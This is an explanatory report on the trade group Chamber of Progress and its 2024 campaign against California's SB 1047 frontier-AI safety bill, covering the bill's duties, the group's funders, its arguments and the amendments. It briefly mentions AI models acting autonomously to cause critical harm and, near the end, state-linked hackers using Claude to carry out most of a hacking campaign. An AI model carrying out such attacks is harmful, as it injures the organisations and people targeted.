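# Chamber of Progress and the 2024 campaign for a veto of California's SB 1047

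## The bill, the group that opposed it and its funders

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Chamber of Progress, a trade association funded by technology companies, had opposed the bill since March and asked Newsom in August to veto it.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. "Frontier" models are the most capable AI systems of their day. Wiener worried that future ones might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and that no federal law required their makers to check for these risks. Legislators amended the bill repeatedly before it reached the governor, and several arguments against it concern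 wording they had already removed.

### What the final bill required

The main duties fell on the developer of a "covered model", which the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined as a model whose training both used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning they adjusted the finished model by training it on additional data, became the developer of a new covered model if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A startup that spent less than that adapting someone else's model did not become the developer of a covered model. From 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency was to reset the two computing thresholds every year, but it could not change the dollar thresholds, which were adjusted only for inflation.

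The bill defined "critical harm" narrowly, as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other harm of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

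The bill required a developer to secure its model against theft and misuse and write a "safety and security protocol" before training began. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the state's Attorney General the full one on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

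The standard for these duties was "reasonable care", which replaced the earlier "reasonable assurance". Under reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, a developer is liable for failing to take the precautions that a sensible developer would have taken, but does not guarantee the outcome. A court was to consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, which left developers some uncertainty about what would suffice, though the comparison with other developers tied the standard to industry practice.

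The bill's shutdown requirement drew much of the attention. A developer had to be able to promptly halt training and shut down every copy it controlled of the model and any derivative models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. They had no duty to be able to shut down copies running on other people's machines, because they no longer controlled them. A developer also had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

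The bill would have required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. A senior officer would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Employees would be protected from retaliation for taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, including concerns about models too small for the rest of the law to cover. Developers would also have to run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who had used it.

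Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

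Companies that rent out computing had duties of their own. The operator of a large cluster, one capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model and ask whether the customer meant to do so. (At that speed, a cluster running flat out reaches 10^26 operations in under twelve days.)

The bill would also have created two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with a seat for the open-source community and another for industry, would have approved the agency's regulations. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers and startups. Supporters often listed CalCompute among the bill's benefits, but the final text provided only for a plan, and that part would have taken effect only if a later state budget funded it.

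### Passage and the governor's choice

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved that version by 30 to 9 the next day. Senate opposition grew even though the amendments had mostly softened the bill.

A California bill becomes law without the governor's signature if he neither signs nor vetoes it by the deadline, so opponents of SB 1047 needed Newsom to veto it. The legislature delivered the bill to him on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and his deadline was 30 September, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting chiefly that it singled out models by size and cost.

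Lawmakers can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, or 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short. The session ended on 30 November without an override.

### Chamber of Progress

Chamber of Progress is separate from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, both of which also opposed SB 1047. Adam Kovacevich incorporated it in Virginia in November 2020 and launched it publicly in March 2021. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reported that he had led Google's policy and external affairs team, run government relations for the scooter company Lime and worked for Democrats in Congress.

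Chamber of Progress launched two months after Joe Biden took office, when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and were increasingly hostile to large technology companies. Kovacevich told Axios that the industry's long political honeymoon had ended and that the next step was "marriage counseling". His group would support policies Democrats already wanted, such as a stronger safety net and action on climate change, while defending the industry on competition law and Section 230, the federal provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In its first letter against SB 1047, on 11 March 2024, Chamber of Progress (2024) introduced itself as a tech industry association working for "a more inclusive country" and objected that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation.

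Chamber of Progress is exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such groups promote the common interests of a line of business. They can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, and they do not have to publish what each member pays.

### Who the corporate partners were in 2024

Chamber of Progress calls the companies that fund it "corporate partners". No complete list for 2024 is available. Google is on all the lists from other years in the table below, but Meta (formerly Facebook) and Twitter are on only some of them.

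The best evidence from 2024 about the group's backers is one sentence in Cho (2024), *Big Tech Launches Campaign to Defend AI Use*, published in The Hollywood Reporter in June while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. It described the group as a coalition "whose members include Amazon, Apple and Meta". A year earlier, as the Assembly passed a bill to make platforms pay for news, The Michigan Star, a conservative site, reported in *Big Tech-Backed Group Tries to Kill California Bill Because It Could Help* that the group's partner page listed Google and Meta. Two later articles, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) and Dayen (2025), *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases*, named Google but not Meta as a current backer.

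| Date | Source | Companies named |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Axios | Amazon, Automattic, DoorDash, Facebook, Getaround, Google, Instacart, Lime, Twitter, Uber, Waymo, Wing, Zillow |
| June 2023 | The Michigan Star | Google, Meta |
| June 2024 | Cho | Amazon, Apple, Meta |
| August 2025 | Bloomberg Government | Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz, Apple, Google |
| October 2025 | Dayen | Airbnb, Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz, Apple, Coinbase, Google, Intuit, Midjourney, Nvidia, Ripple, Uber; Meta and Twitter as past partners |

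Amazon, Apple and Meta were therefore partners at least midway through the fight over SB 1047. Google very probably was too, since it is listed both before and after, and Cho's use of "include" suggests a partial list. Meta left between June 2024 and October 2025. It is unknown whether Twitter was a partner in 2024, since only the founding list names it as a current partner.

The 2025 list does not establish who was a member in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, and Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train most large models, may have joined after the veto. The evidence that Midjourney, an image-generation company, was a member by 2024 is slightly better. Dayen reported that Jess Miers, the group's in-house attorney until 2024, had led its efforts to defend Midjourney as a member.

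Few of these companies had any chance of training a covered model. Google and Meta were the most likely to, since both were already building frontier models. Both also opposed SB 1047 in their own names. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted letters to lawmakers in which Meta warned that the bill would deter innovation and Google warned that it would damage California's standing. Amazon and Apple were developing models and could afford a $100 million training run, but it is less clear whether either was planning one on that scale. Amazon and Google also had a stake as sellers of cloud computing, because the bill would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters. It would have had little direct effect on Uber, DoorDash or Zillow. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers the bill most obviously targeted, appear on none of the lists.

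### The money

Chamber of Progress does not disclose how much each company gives. Its total revenue and spending are public because most tax-exempt organisations must file an annual return, Form 990, with the federal tax authority. *Chamber Of Progress*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings, lists revenue of $10.6 million in 2021, $29.9 million in 2022, $8.7 million in 2023 and $9.7 million in 2024. Spending also peaked in 2022, at $24.2 million, and was $8.2 million in 2024.

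The group fought SB 1047 in a fairly ordinary year, on about a third of its 2022 budget. It reported over 98 percent of its 2024 revenue under "program services", the heading trade associations normally use for members' dues, and none under "contributions". Its return listed nine salaried staff by name, including Kovacevich, at $524,064, and a director for the western region.

These figures cover the group's work across the whole country and on every issue, from app stores to ticket resale, so they do not show what it spent on SB 1047. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their spending, and those reports could narrow the amount down. The amount Chamber of Progress reported for the 2023–24 session has not been established, so any estimate of the campaign's cost would be a guess.

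### Whether the partners decide its positions

Critics have called Chamber of Progress a front group almost since it opened. Sarah Miller, who ran the anti-monopoly American Economic Liberties Project, called it an "astroturf group", meaning a corporate campaign disguised as an independent movement. Jane Chung of the consumer group Public Citizen said it used progressive slogans to advance corporate interests. Katie Paul directs the Tech Transparency Project, which tracks technology companies' funding of advocacy groups. She told Pluribus News that such groups might brand themselves for one party or the other but were "rowing in the same direction", against regulation. But Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the group in 2021 and said his party would work with it on technology policy.

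Among the group's funders, Google attracts the most suspicion. In spring 2021 Politico obtained an email in which a member of Google's public affairs staff asked colleagues to help find candidates for a job at Chamber of Progress and said Google was in "regular communication" with the group. Dayen later wrote of leaked emails showing "ongoing coordination", and said several of Kovacevich's colleagues and board members had worked with him at Google. The 2021 email is weaker evidence than that phrase implies. It shows a funder helping with recruitment in the group's first months, not choosing a policy, and it predates SB 1047 by almost three years.

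Chamber of Progress has consistently said that its funders do not control its positions. Kovacevich said at the launch that companies would pay but would neither sit on the board nor vote on policy, and that this set his group apart from others in Washington. The group's *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) stated in a closing notice that partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions" and that the group did not speak for individual companies. Meta, a funder, has written that it does not always agree with the organisations it belongs to.

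There is no evidence that this account of the formal rules is false. But funders can have influence without a vote, because a company that dislikes the group's work can stop paying, and Chamber of Progress has almost no other income. The group's record is a better guide to that influence, and it is mixed. In 2021 it backed a rise in corporate taxes, which its partners would have had to pay. On questions closer to their businesses, it has usually taken their side. It opposed new antitrust bills, opposed reclassifying gig drivers as employees, and criticised the effort to unionise an Amazon warehouse in Alabama. Its opposition to SB 1047 fits this pattern, at least for Google and Meta. Nothing public shows that either company told Chamber of Progress to oppose the bill, and neither would have needed to, because Kovacevich had founded the group to make the industry's case to Democrats, and SB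 1047 was a Democrat's bill that two of the industry's largest companies were already fighting.

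## Opposition in the legislature, March to August 2024

Todd O'Boyle, Chamber of Progress's senior director for technology policy, set out the group's case in a letter of 11 March 2024 to Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. The letter responded to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) as Wiener introduced it on 7 February. That version differed a good deal from the final text. It had no cost threshold, and it created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. It also directed developers to determine whether they could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that they could reasonably rule out a model's having, or coming close to having, a "hazardous capability". A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological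 weapon, that would be significantly harder to cause without the model.

Wiener amended the bill on 20 March, and Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysed that version for a hearing on 2 April. Their analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), quoted O'Boyle at length, answered some of his points and listed nine opponents. Chamber of Progress had written separately from the coalition that CalChamber led.

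### The letter of 11 March

O'Boyle first argued that lawmakers who feared misuse should target the people who misuse AI, or risky applications, rather than the companies that train the models. He was right that the duties fell on those companies, since the bill's definition of a developer excluded end users and anyone building an application on someone else's model. But the worst misuse was already illegal, and the threat of prosecution may do little to deter someone willing to kill thousands of people. The bill also covered cases in which nobody misused a model but it did $500 million of damage acting on its own. And before releasing a model that it had not been able to clear, a developer had to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace a critical harm to the user responsible.

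O'Boyle also called the threats "speculative fiction" with "no basis in reality". Committee staff singled out this claim because leading researchers and executives had publicly said the opposite. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That July, Amazon, Google and Meta were among seven companies that promised the White House they would test models before release for dangers including biosecurity and cybersecurity. It was odd for Chamber of Progress to dismiss as fiction a risk that some of its corporate partners had agreed to test for. However, such statements do not prove that the danger is real, and Wiener told the committee that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities.

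His most serious claim was that the bill would "bring covered model development to a halt". He reasoned that nobody knows what a model can do until it is trained, so no developer could make a positive safety determination beforehand. Staff agreed that most developers probably could not. But the bill only required a developer to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination". A developer that could not make one could still train the model after securing it against theft, making sure it could be shut down and writing a safety protocol. The developer would then test the finished model and try again to make the determination. A model that still did not qualify could go on sale with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Staff corrected CalChamber's coalition, which had misread the bill in the same way and called the requirement a catch-22.

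O'Boyle's point about unknowable capabilities does apply to two other provisions. Before training, the protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would count as safe. A developer also could not start training if there was an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, so it had to judge capabilities that did not yet exist.

O'Boyle next complained in the letter that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm from third parties who modified a model. O'Boyle quoted a line from the definition of hazardous capability, which counted a capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. That line is about testing and does not make a developer liable for whatever a third party does with its model. Further training can remove a model's safeguards,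 so tests of the unmodified version may miss what the model can do.

O'Boyle would have had a stronger argument if he had quoted another provision. It required developers to have reasonable safeguards before releasing a model without a positive determination, to stop people from using the model, or any model derived from it, to cause a critical harm. This was a heavy demand on developers of open-weight models, though it covered only catastrophic harms and did not require perfect safeguards.

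O'Boyle praised CalCompute but said it did not outweigh the bill's faults. Its benefit was limited because neither the February text nor the final one funded it. He closed with benefits of AI that he thought the bill threatened, including schoolchildren's conversations with historical figures, treatments for Alzheimer's disease and cheaper film-making. Most of these are applications, and the bill put no duties on companies that build applications on other companies' models. It could have hurt such applications only indirectly, by making the underlying models scarcer or more expensive.

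### Derivative models and startups

O'Boyle's argument about competition was more original. He claimed that the bill favoured "the largest incumbent AI models and models built upon them", and that this would discourage new models and entrench the leading companies.

The February text defined a derivative model as a copy of an existing model, modified or not, or an existing model combined with other software. Independently trained models were not derivative. The main duties, from the safety determination to the annual certification, applied only to covered models that were not derivative. A company that built on someone else's model was therefore exempt from these duties, unlike one that trained its own model from scratch above the threshold.

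An incumbent such as Google would still have had to meet every requirement in the bill for a new model trained from scratch with more than 10^26 operations. Models already on the market fell outside the bill mainly because they were too small. Wiener told the committee that the largest had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The derivative exemption mainly helped companies, many of them startups, that build products on other people's models.

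For a startup, then, the outcome depended on what it was building:

- If it built an application on an existing model such as GPT-4, it was exempt.
- If it trained its own model well below the frontier, it was below the threshold and had no duties.
- If it trained its own model with more than 10^26 operations, it was covered. Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, put the cost of such a model at $100 million or more.

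The argument could therefore apply only to newcomers rich enough to train a frontier model. Compliance might have taken a larger share of their budgets than of Google's, and a few might have decided to build on an incumbent's model instead. But the bill also had two provisions that helped newcomers, which O'Boyle did not mention. The first let a developer make the safety determination before training if its model would perform worse on the relevant benchmarks than one already cleared, so a company a step behind the leaders could rely on their results. The second required cloud companies and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices and not discriminate between customers. Another co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, defended this rule as protection for startups against Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

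Chamber of Progress warned about the power of large incumbents even though its corporate partners included Amazon and Meta. Those partnerships are a reason to check the argument, but they don't make it wrong, since a company can dislike a law's costs and still gain an advantage from it over smaller rivals. The bill's text counts against the argument, because it would have placed the most duties on the companies training the largest models.

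The February definitions had two real problems. First, a model could count as covered, however little it had cost, if it was likely to match the performance of models above the computing threshold. As training became cheaper, a startup might have reached that level on a modest budget. Committee staff called the definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. O'Boyle's letter did not mention this problem. Second, the derivative exemption had no upper limit. A company could have retrained someone else's model at enormous expense and still had a derivative model, while the original developer remained responsible for work it had no part in. O'Boyle was right that this unequal treatment was hard to justify.

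In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, published on 20 May, Wiener (2024) acknowledged good-faith concerns that the wording might burden smaller developers and academics, and said he was considering changes to both definitions. He made those changes in June. They allowed him to say in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), a letter of 1 July to a startup incubator and a venture capital firm, that the bill applied only to developers who spent at least $100 million training a model or used massive amounts of computing to fine-tune one.

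He also said without qualification that startups were not covered, which was nearly true by then. His office had been more careful in February, writing in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that the duties did not apply to "startups developing less potent models". A startup that spent $100 million on a single model would have been covered. Some developers that were not companies might have been covered too. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source platform Hugging Face, made this point to Goldman (2024) in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, noting that public bodies, philanthropies and coalitions of researchers also train large models.

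### The campaign page and the perjury dispute

After the Senate vote in May, the fight over the bill moved to the Assembly and intensified. In the third week of June, Chamber of Progress launched an online petition against the bill, according to the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The group also published a campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The page is undated, but it quotes wording added to the bill after 16 April and disputes Wiener's denial that the bill threatened prison, so it probably dates from the same period.

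Much of the page is a list of opponents. It includes all eight other organisations that had opposed the bill at the April hearing, along with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), several think tanks, open-source advocates and individual researchers, but not Amazon, Apple, Google or Meta. The page also quotes a group called Freedom with AI, which accuses big companies with closed models of using the bill for "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to their own advantage.

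The page repeated the derivative-model argument in a more confused form. It described frontier models as the tools startups use to build applications, and criticized the bill for treating them more harshly than derivative models, "favored by large companies". But an application that a startup builds on a frontier model is a derivative under the bill's definition, so the startup would have received the lighter treatment. Jess Miers, the group's lawyer, made the sounder point that developers would have to pay for compliance long before they knew whether a product was viable. This was true of anyone training a covered model, though at that scale they were already spending a very large sum on computing for an unproven product.

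The page also made the outdated claim that anyone developing a covered model "must affirm" that it had no hazardous capability. The 16 April version of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption", which a developer could claim but did not have to. A later version on the legislative tracking site LegiPlex contains the exact wording the page quoted and still makes the exemption optional.

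The page's most alarming claim, which came from this misreading, was that developers would have to imagine every bad outcome of anyone ever using their tool, and that if they failed they could be charged with perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. The bill did require certifications "under penalty of perjury", and the four-year maximum is correct. Y Combinator, the startup incubator, made a similar argument to Assembly committee chairs, writing that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

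In his July letter, Wiener called this a scare tactic. He was right about the law. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. He had also acknowledged in May that the bill contained a criminal penalty, for "intentionally lying to the government". The remaining fear was of investigation, because executives would be swearing to a judgment about a technology that often surprises its makers. The 20 March version of the bill had eased the civil side of that worry. It treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

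Chamber of Progress showed how perjury might arise with an example from Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who had written about the bill in The Orange County Register. In the example, a hacker with poor English asks a model to write a professional email, then uses the email to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. The hacker writes all the malicious code himself. Ball argued that the AI company might still be investigated for perjury, which he compared to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

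The example captures a real difficulty, since the same email can be innocent or criminal depending on who uses it, and a model cannot detect which. But it illustrates this bill poorly. The bill counted a capability as hazardous only if it made a catastrophe significantly easier to cause than it would be without a covered model, and a hacker can get a fluent email from a smaller model or a friend. Even if the attack had done $500 million of damage, the company would not have committed perjury unless it had lied in its certification.

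The page's constitutional argument was that computer code is speech and that the bill was a "prior restraint", meaning a government block on speech in advance. It cited two Supreme Court cases, Reno v. ACLU, on indecent material on the internet, and Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association, on the sale of violent video games to minors. Neither settled whether training or releasing an AI model is speech. Wiener stressed that developers would not need a licence, which makes the bill look less like a classic prior restraint. But the bill would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and courts could have ordered a developer to delete one. No court ruled on the question, because the bill did not become law.

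The page also predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its offices were.

### What the amendments changed

Wiener announced his last major amendments on 15 August, and LegiScan dates the revised texts to 19 and 22 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, presented the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a response to industry, academic and open-source critics. Some of their objections had already led to changes in the spring.

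| Objection | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot certify safety before training | Optional exemption in place of the required determination | 16 April |
| Startups might be covered | $100 million cost threshold | June |
| Heavily modified models escape the rules | Duties for anyone fine-tuning on a very large scale | June |
| Smaller modifiers need certainty | $10 million floor for fine-tuning | August |
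| Developers might go to prison | Removal of the perjury penalty | August |
| Developers cannot rule out every harm | "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" | August |
| Developers cannot specify tests before training | Specific tests due before release instead | August |
| Developers answer for other people's misuse | Only harms the developer caused or materially enabled | August |
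| A new regulator adds bureaucracy | Removal of the Frontier Model Division | August |

The optional exemption was removed after a June analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed eliminating it, a change that would leave every developer of a covered model with the same basic duties.

The perjury change fully met the objection. Developers would now send the Attorney General a "statement of compliance". The bill created no new crime, although existing law on false documents still applied. As late as July, Daniel Jeffries, who runs the startup Kentaurus AI, had told Goldman that the perjury requirement showed the essence of the bill had not changed.

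He had also complained about a small unelected board imposing vague standards, and on that he got only part of what he wanted. The Frontier Model Division was eliminated, but its most important powers went to the existing Government Operations Agency, and the board overseeing the work grew from five members to nine. O'Boyle had not objected to the division in his March letter.

Amendments in August changed the standard to "reasonable care", which answered the complaint that developers would have to foresee everything. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* pointed out that AI developers already owed this duty, so the bill largely spelled out what it meant for frontier models. Critics could still object that the standard was vague. The amendments also limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, which reduced the risk of a lawsuit over paperwork.

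In his March letter, O'Boyle had attacked the exemption for derivative models as unfair. In June Wiener narrowed the exemption, so that companies modifying a model on a huge scale took on duties of their own. In August he guaranteed it for everyone spending less than $10 million. The new line was more defensible than the original, but it kept the unequal treatment O'Boyle had objected to, and the small companies he said he was worried about were among those that benefited.

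Startups also lost the uniform-pricing rule in August, when Wiener dropped it from the bill. The rule was meant to stop large cloud companies from favouring some customers over others. Calvin attributed the removal to feedback from startups as well as larger companies about the rule's unintended consequences.

The new language on "materially enabled" harms addressed cases like Ball's phishing email, where the model gave the attacker little that was not available elsewhere. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over what people might do with modified copies, a duty that mattered most to companies releasing their models openly. O'Boyle's first objection was that the law should target people who misuse AI rather than developers, and Wiener could not have met it without abandoning the bill. Chamber of Progress remained opposed and joined seven other organisations in a letter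 to the governor, which the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

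## The request for a veto, August and September 2024

Chamber of Progress released the joint letter to Newsom on 28 August 2024, the day the Assembly passed SB 1047. The letter asked him to veto the bill, which had not yet reached his desk. Its eight signatories were Chamber of Progress; NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies; the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank; TechFreedom, another think tank; Engine, which speaks for startups; Context Fund, which campaigned on behalf of researchers and startups; and two regional business groups, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. NetChoice (2024) posted a copy dated only "August 2024", while the R Street Institute dated its copy 27 August.

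Chamber of Progress probably wrote at least part of the letter. A line praising California's "engineering talent, world-class universities, and entrepreneurial zeal" also appears, almost word for word, on its earlier campaign page. The letter addressed the bill as amended in August and left out the earlier claims about perjury, derivative models and free speech.

No separate September letter from Chamber of Progress to Newsom is known. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent its own request for a veto on 6 September. The 14 organisations that signed it did not include Chamber of Progress, although the Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both requests.

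O'Boyle added his own name to an online *Open Letter* asking for a veto, which focused on the harm its organisers expected the bill to do to open-source AI and small businesses. He is number 132 on a list of 228 names, a few of which appear twice. If the names are in order of signing, he signed between 9 and 16 September. Daniel Jeffries, at number 23, mentioned a damning European report released on the day he commented, apparently Mario Draghi's of 9 September on the EU's competitiveness, and the organisers last updated the list on 16 September. In his comment, O'Boyle condensed the joint letter, writing that the bill regulated model development instead of "bad actors" to address theoretical harms, while the damage to innovation would be "all too real".

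Just after the Assembly vote, O'Boyle said in his best-known line that the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world", according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. He added that California should not hamstring its leading industry over "a theoretical scenario". Chamber of Progress also called the bill a product of "science fiction fantasies". This argument had not changed after six months of amendments; in March, O'Boyle had called the threats "speculative fiction".

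### Regulating development or misuse

The eight groups accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it "in good faith", but argued that no amendment could fix its basic fault, which was to regulate how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. O'Boyle had made the same argument in March. The groups now also had the support of eight Democratic members of Congress from California, whom they quoted as saying that it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do". One of those members, Ami Bera, had welcomed Chamber of Progress when it launched in 2021.

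The members of Congress had written to Newsom on 15 August, the day Wiener announced his last major amendments but before the revised text was available. Even the earlier text had not required complete control over users, and the final text required only reasonable care.

Their other point, about privacy, had more substance. They warned that developers could hardly certify outcomes without undermining users' rights. The final bill did not require anyone to certify outcomes, but a developer that wanted to catch people misusing its model would probably have had to keep some record of what users did.

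In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied to the members of Congress on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's co-sponsors. He found it surprising that legislators "mired in gridlock" over federal AI rules would obstruct a state that was trying to act. This was a fair answer to anyone who wanted to leave regulation to the federal government, but it did not address the objection about controlling users.

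The groups proposed holding bad actors directly responsible instead, and pointed out that the legislature was already advancing bills to do so. Lawmakers were considering bills that year against election and pornographic deepfakes. Punishing the culprit afterwards is a reasonable response to a faked video, but much less adequate for a biological attack.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made a better argument against the reasonable-care standard in his comment on the open letter. He wrote that companies would have to guess what a court would consider reasonable, and that their safest choice would be to do what everyone else did. New approaches to safety would carry a legal risk, and the result would be an "AI Safety monoculture". Courts were to compare developers' protocols, so developers would have felt pressure to conform. But courts were also to weigh how rigorously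 a developer had investigated the risks, so careful testing of a new method would have counted in the developer's favour. Some conformity might also have helped, if it brought the least careful developers up to the level of the rest.

Supporters replied to the complaint that the bill targeted developers. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, told Axios that the companies "just don't want to face that accountability" (*The controversial AI bill that has divided the tech world*, 2024). That may describe some opponents' motives, but it doesn't show that the bill's duties were workable.

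Current and former employees of leading AI companies offered more useful evidence on 9 September. *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reported their statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harms and to adopt reasonable safeguards. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future, much more capable systems, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had worked at Google. Their experience inside these companies made them well placed to judge what the companies could do. Some of their employers disagreed, including OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

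### Were the harms theoretical?

The joint letter's central claim was that the harms SB 1047 addressed were "entirely theoretical". The groups correctly observed that nobody had used a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build applications, to cause mass casualties. Wiener did not dispute this, but he wanted precautions in place before models could help with such an attack. The absence of an attack in 2024 therefore could not settle whether the bill was needed, which depended on how likely future models were to make one easier.

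The groups cited only one piece of research on existential risk, quoting the claim that large language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. The claim comes from a University of Bath press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), and is broader than what the researchers tested.

Their subject was "emergent abilities", skills that large models seem to acquire without being trained for them. If such skills arise unpredictably, a larger model might have a dangerous one that its developer never expected. A team led by Iryna Gurevych at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with Harish Tayyar Madabushi at Bath, ran thousands of experiments on tasks that were new to the models. Models can answer questions about social situations without specific training, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the models had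 acquired knowledge of those situations. Gurevych's team concluded that the models were combining "in-context learning", the ability to pick up a task from a prompt, with memory and skill with language.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, explains that in-context learning requires no further training. This ability need not improve in sudden jumps as models grow. If Gurevych's team was right, a larger model is less likely to surprise its developer with an entirely new skill.

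That is somewhat reassuring about a model that causes a disaster on its own, which was one of the harms in the bill, but it is little reassurance about misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon supplies the instructions. In its own release, the university acknowledged that people could still misuse the technology, and Gurevych added that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". She thought future research should concentrate on risks such as fake news. The bill also covered harms much smaller than human extinction, starting at $500 million of damage. The groups could fairly have cited Tayyar Madabushi in support of their policy position, since he called it "premature" to regulate on the basis of perceived existential threats, but his experiments did not show that the harms in SB 1047 were unlikely, let alone impossible.

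The release also predicted that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". The prediction was soon out of date. On 12 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step. OpenAI rated its risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as medium, up from low for its predecessor, GPT-4o. Later models were far better at hard problems in mathematics and programming.

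Anthropic, which gave the bill qualified support, had made a different forecast in its own letter to Newsom. It warned that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. No attack had taken place by May 2025, but that month the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a weapon of the kinds OpenAI had tested for.

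In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. This was real harm, and models have become much better at hacking since. But it was espionage, and Anthropic reported nothing like the mass casualties or $500 million of damage that the bill required for a critical harm.

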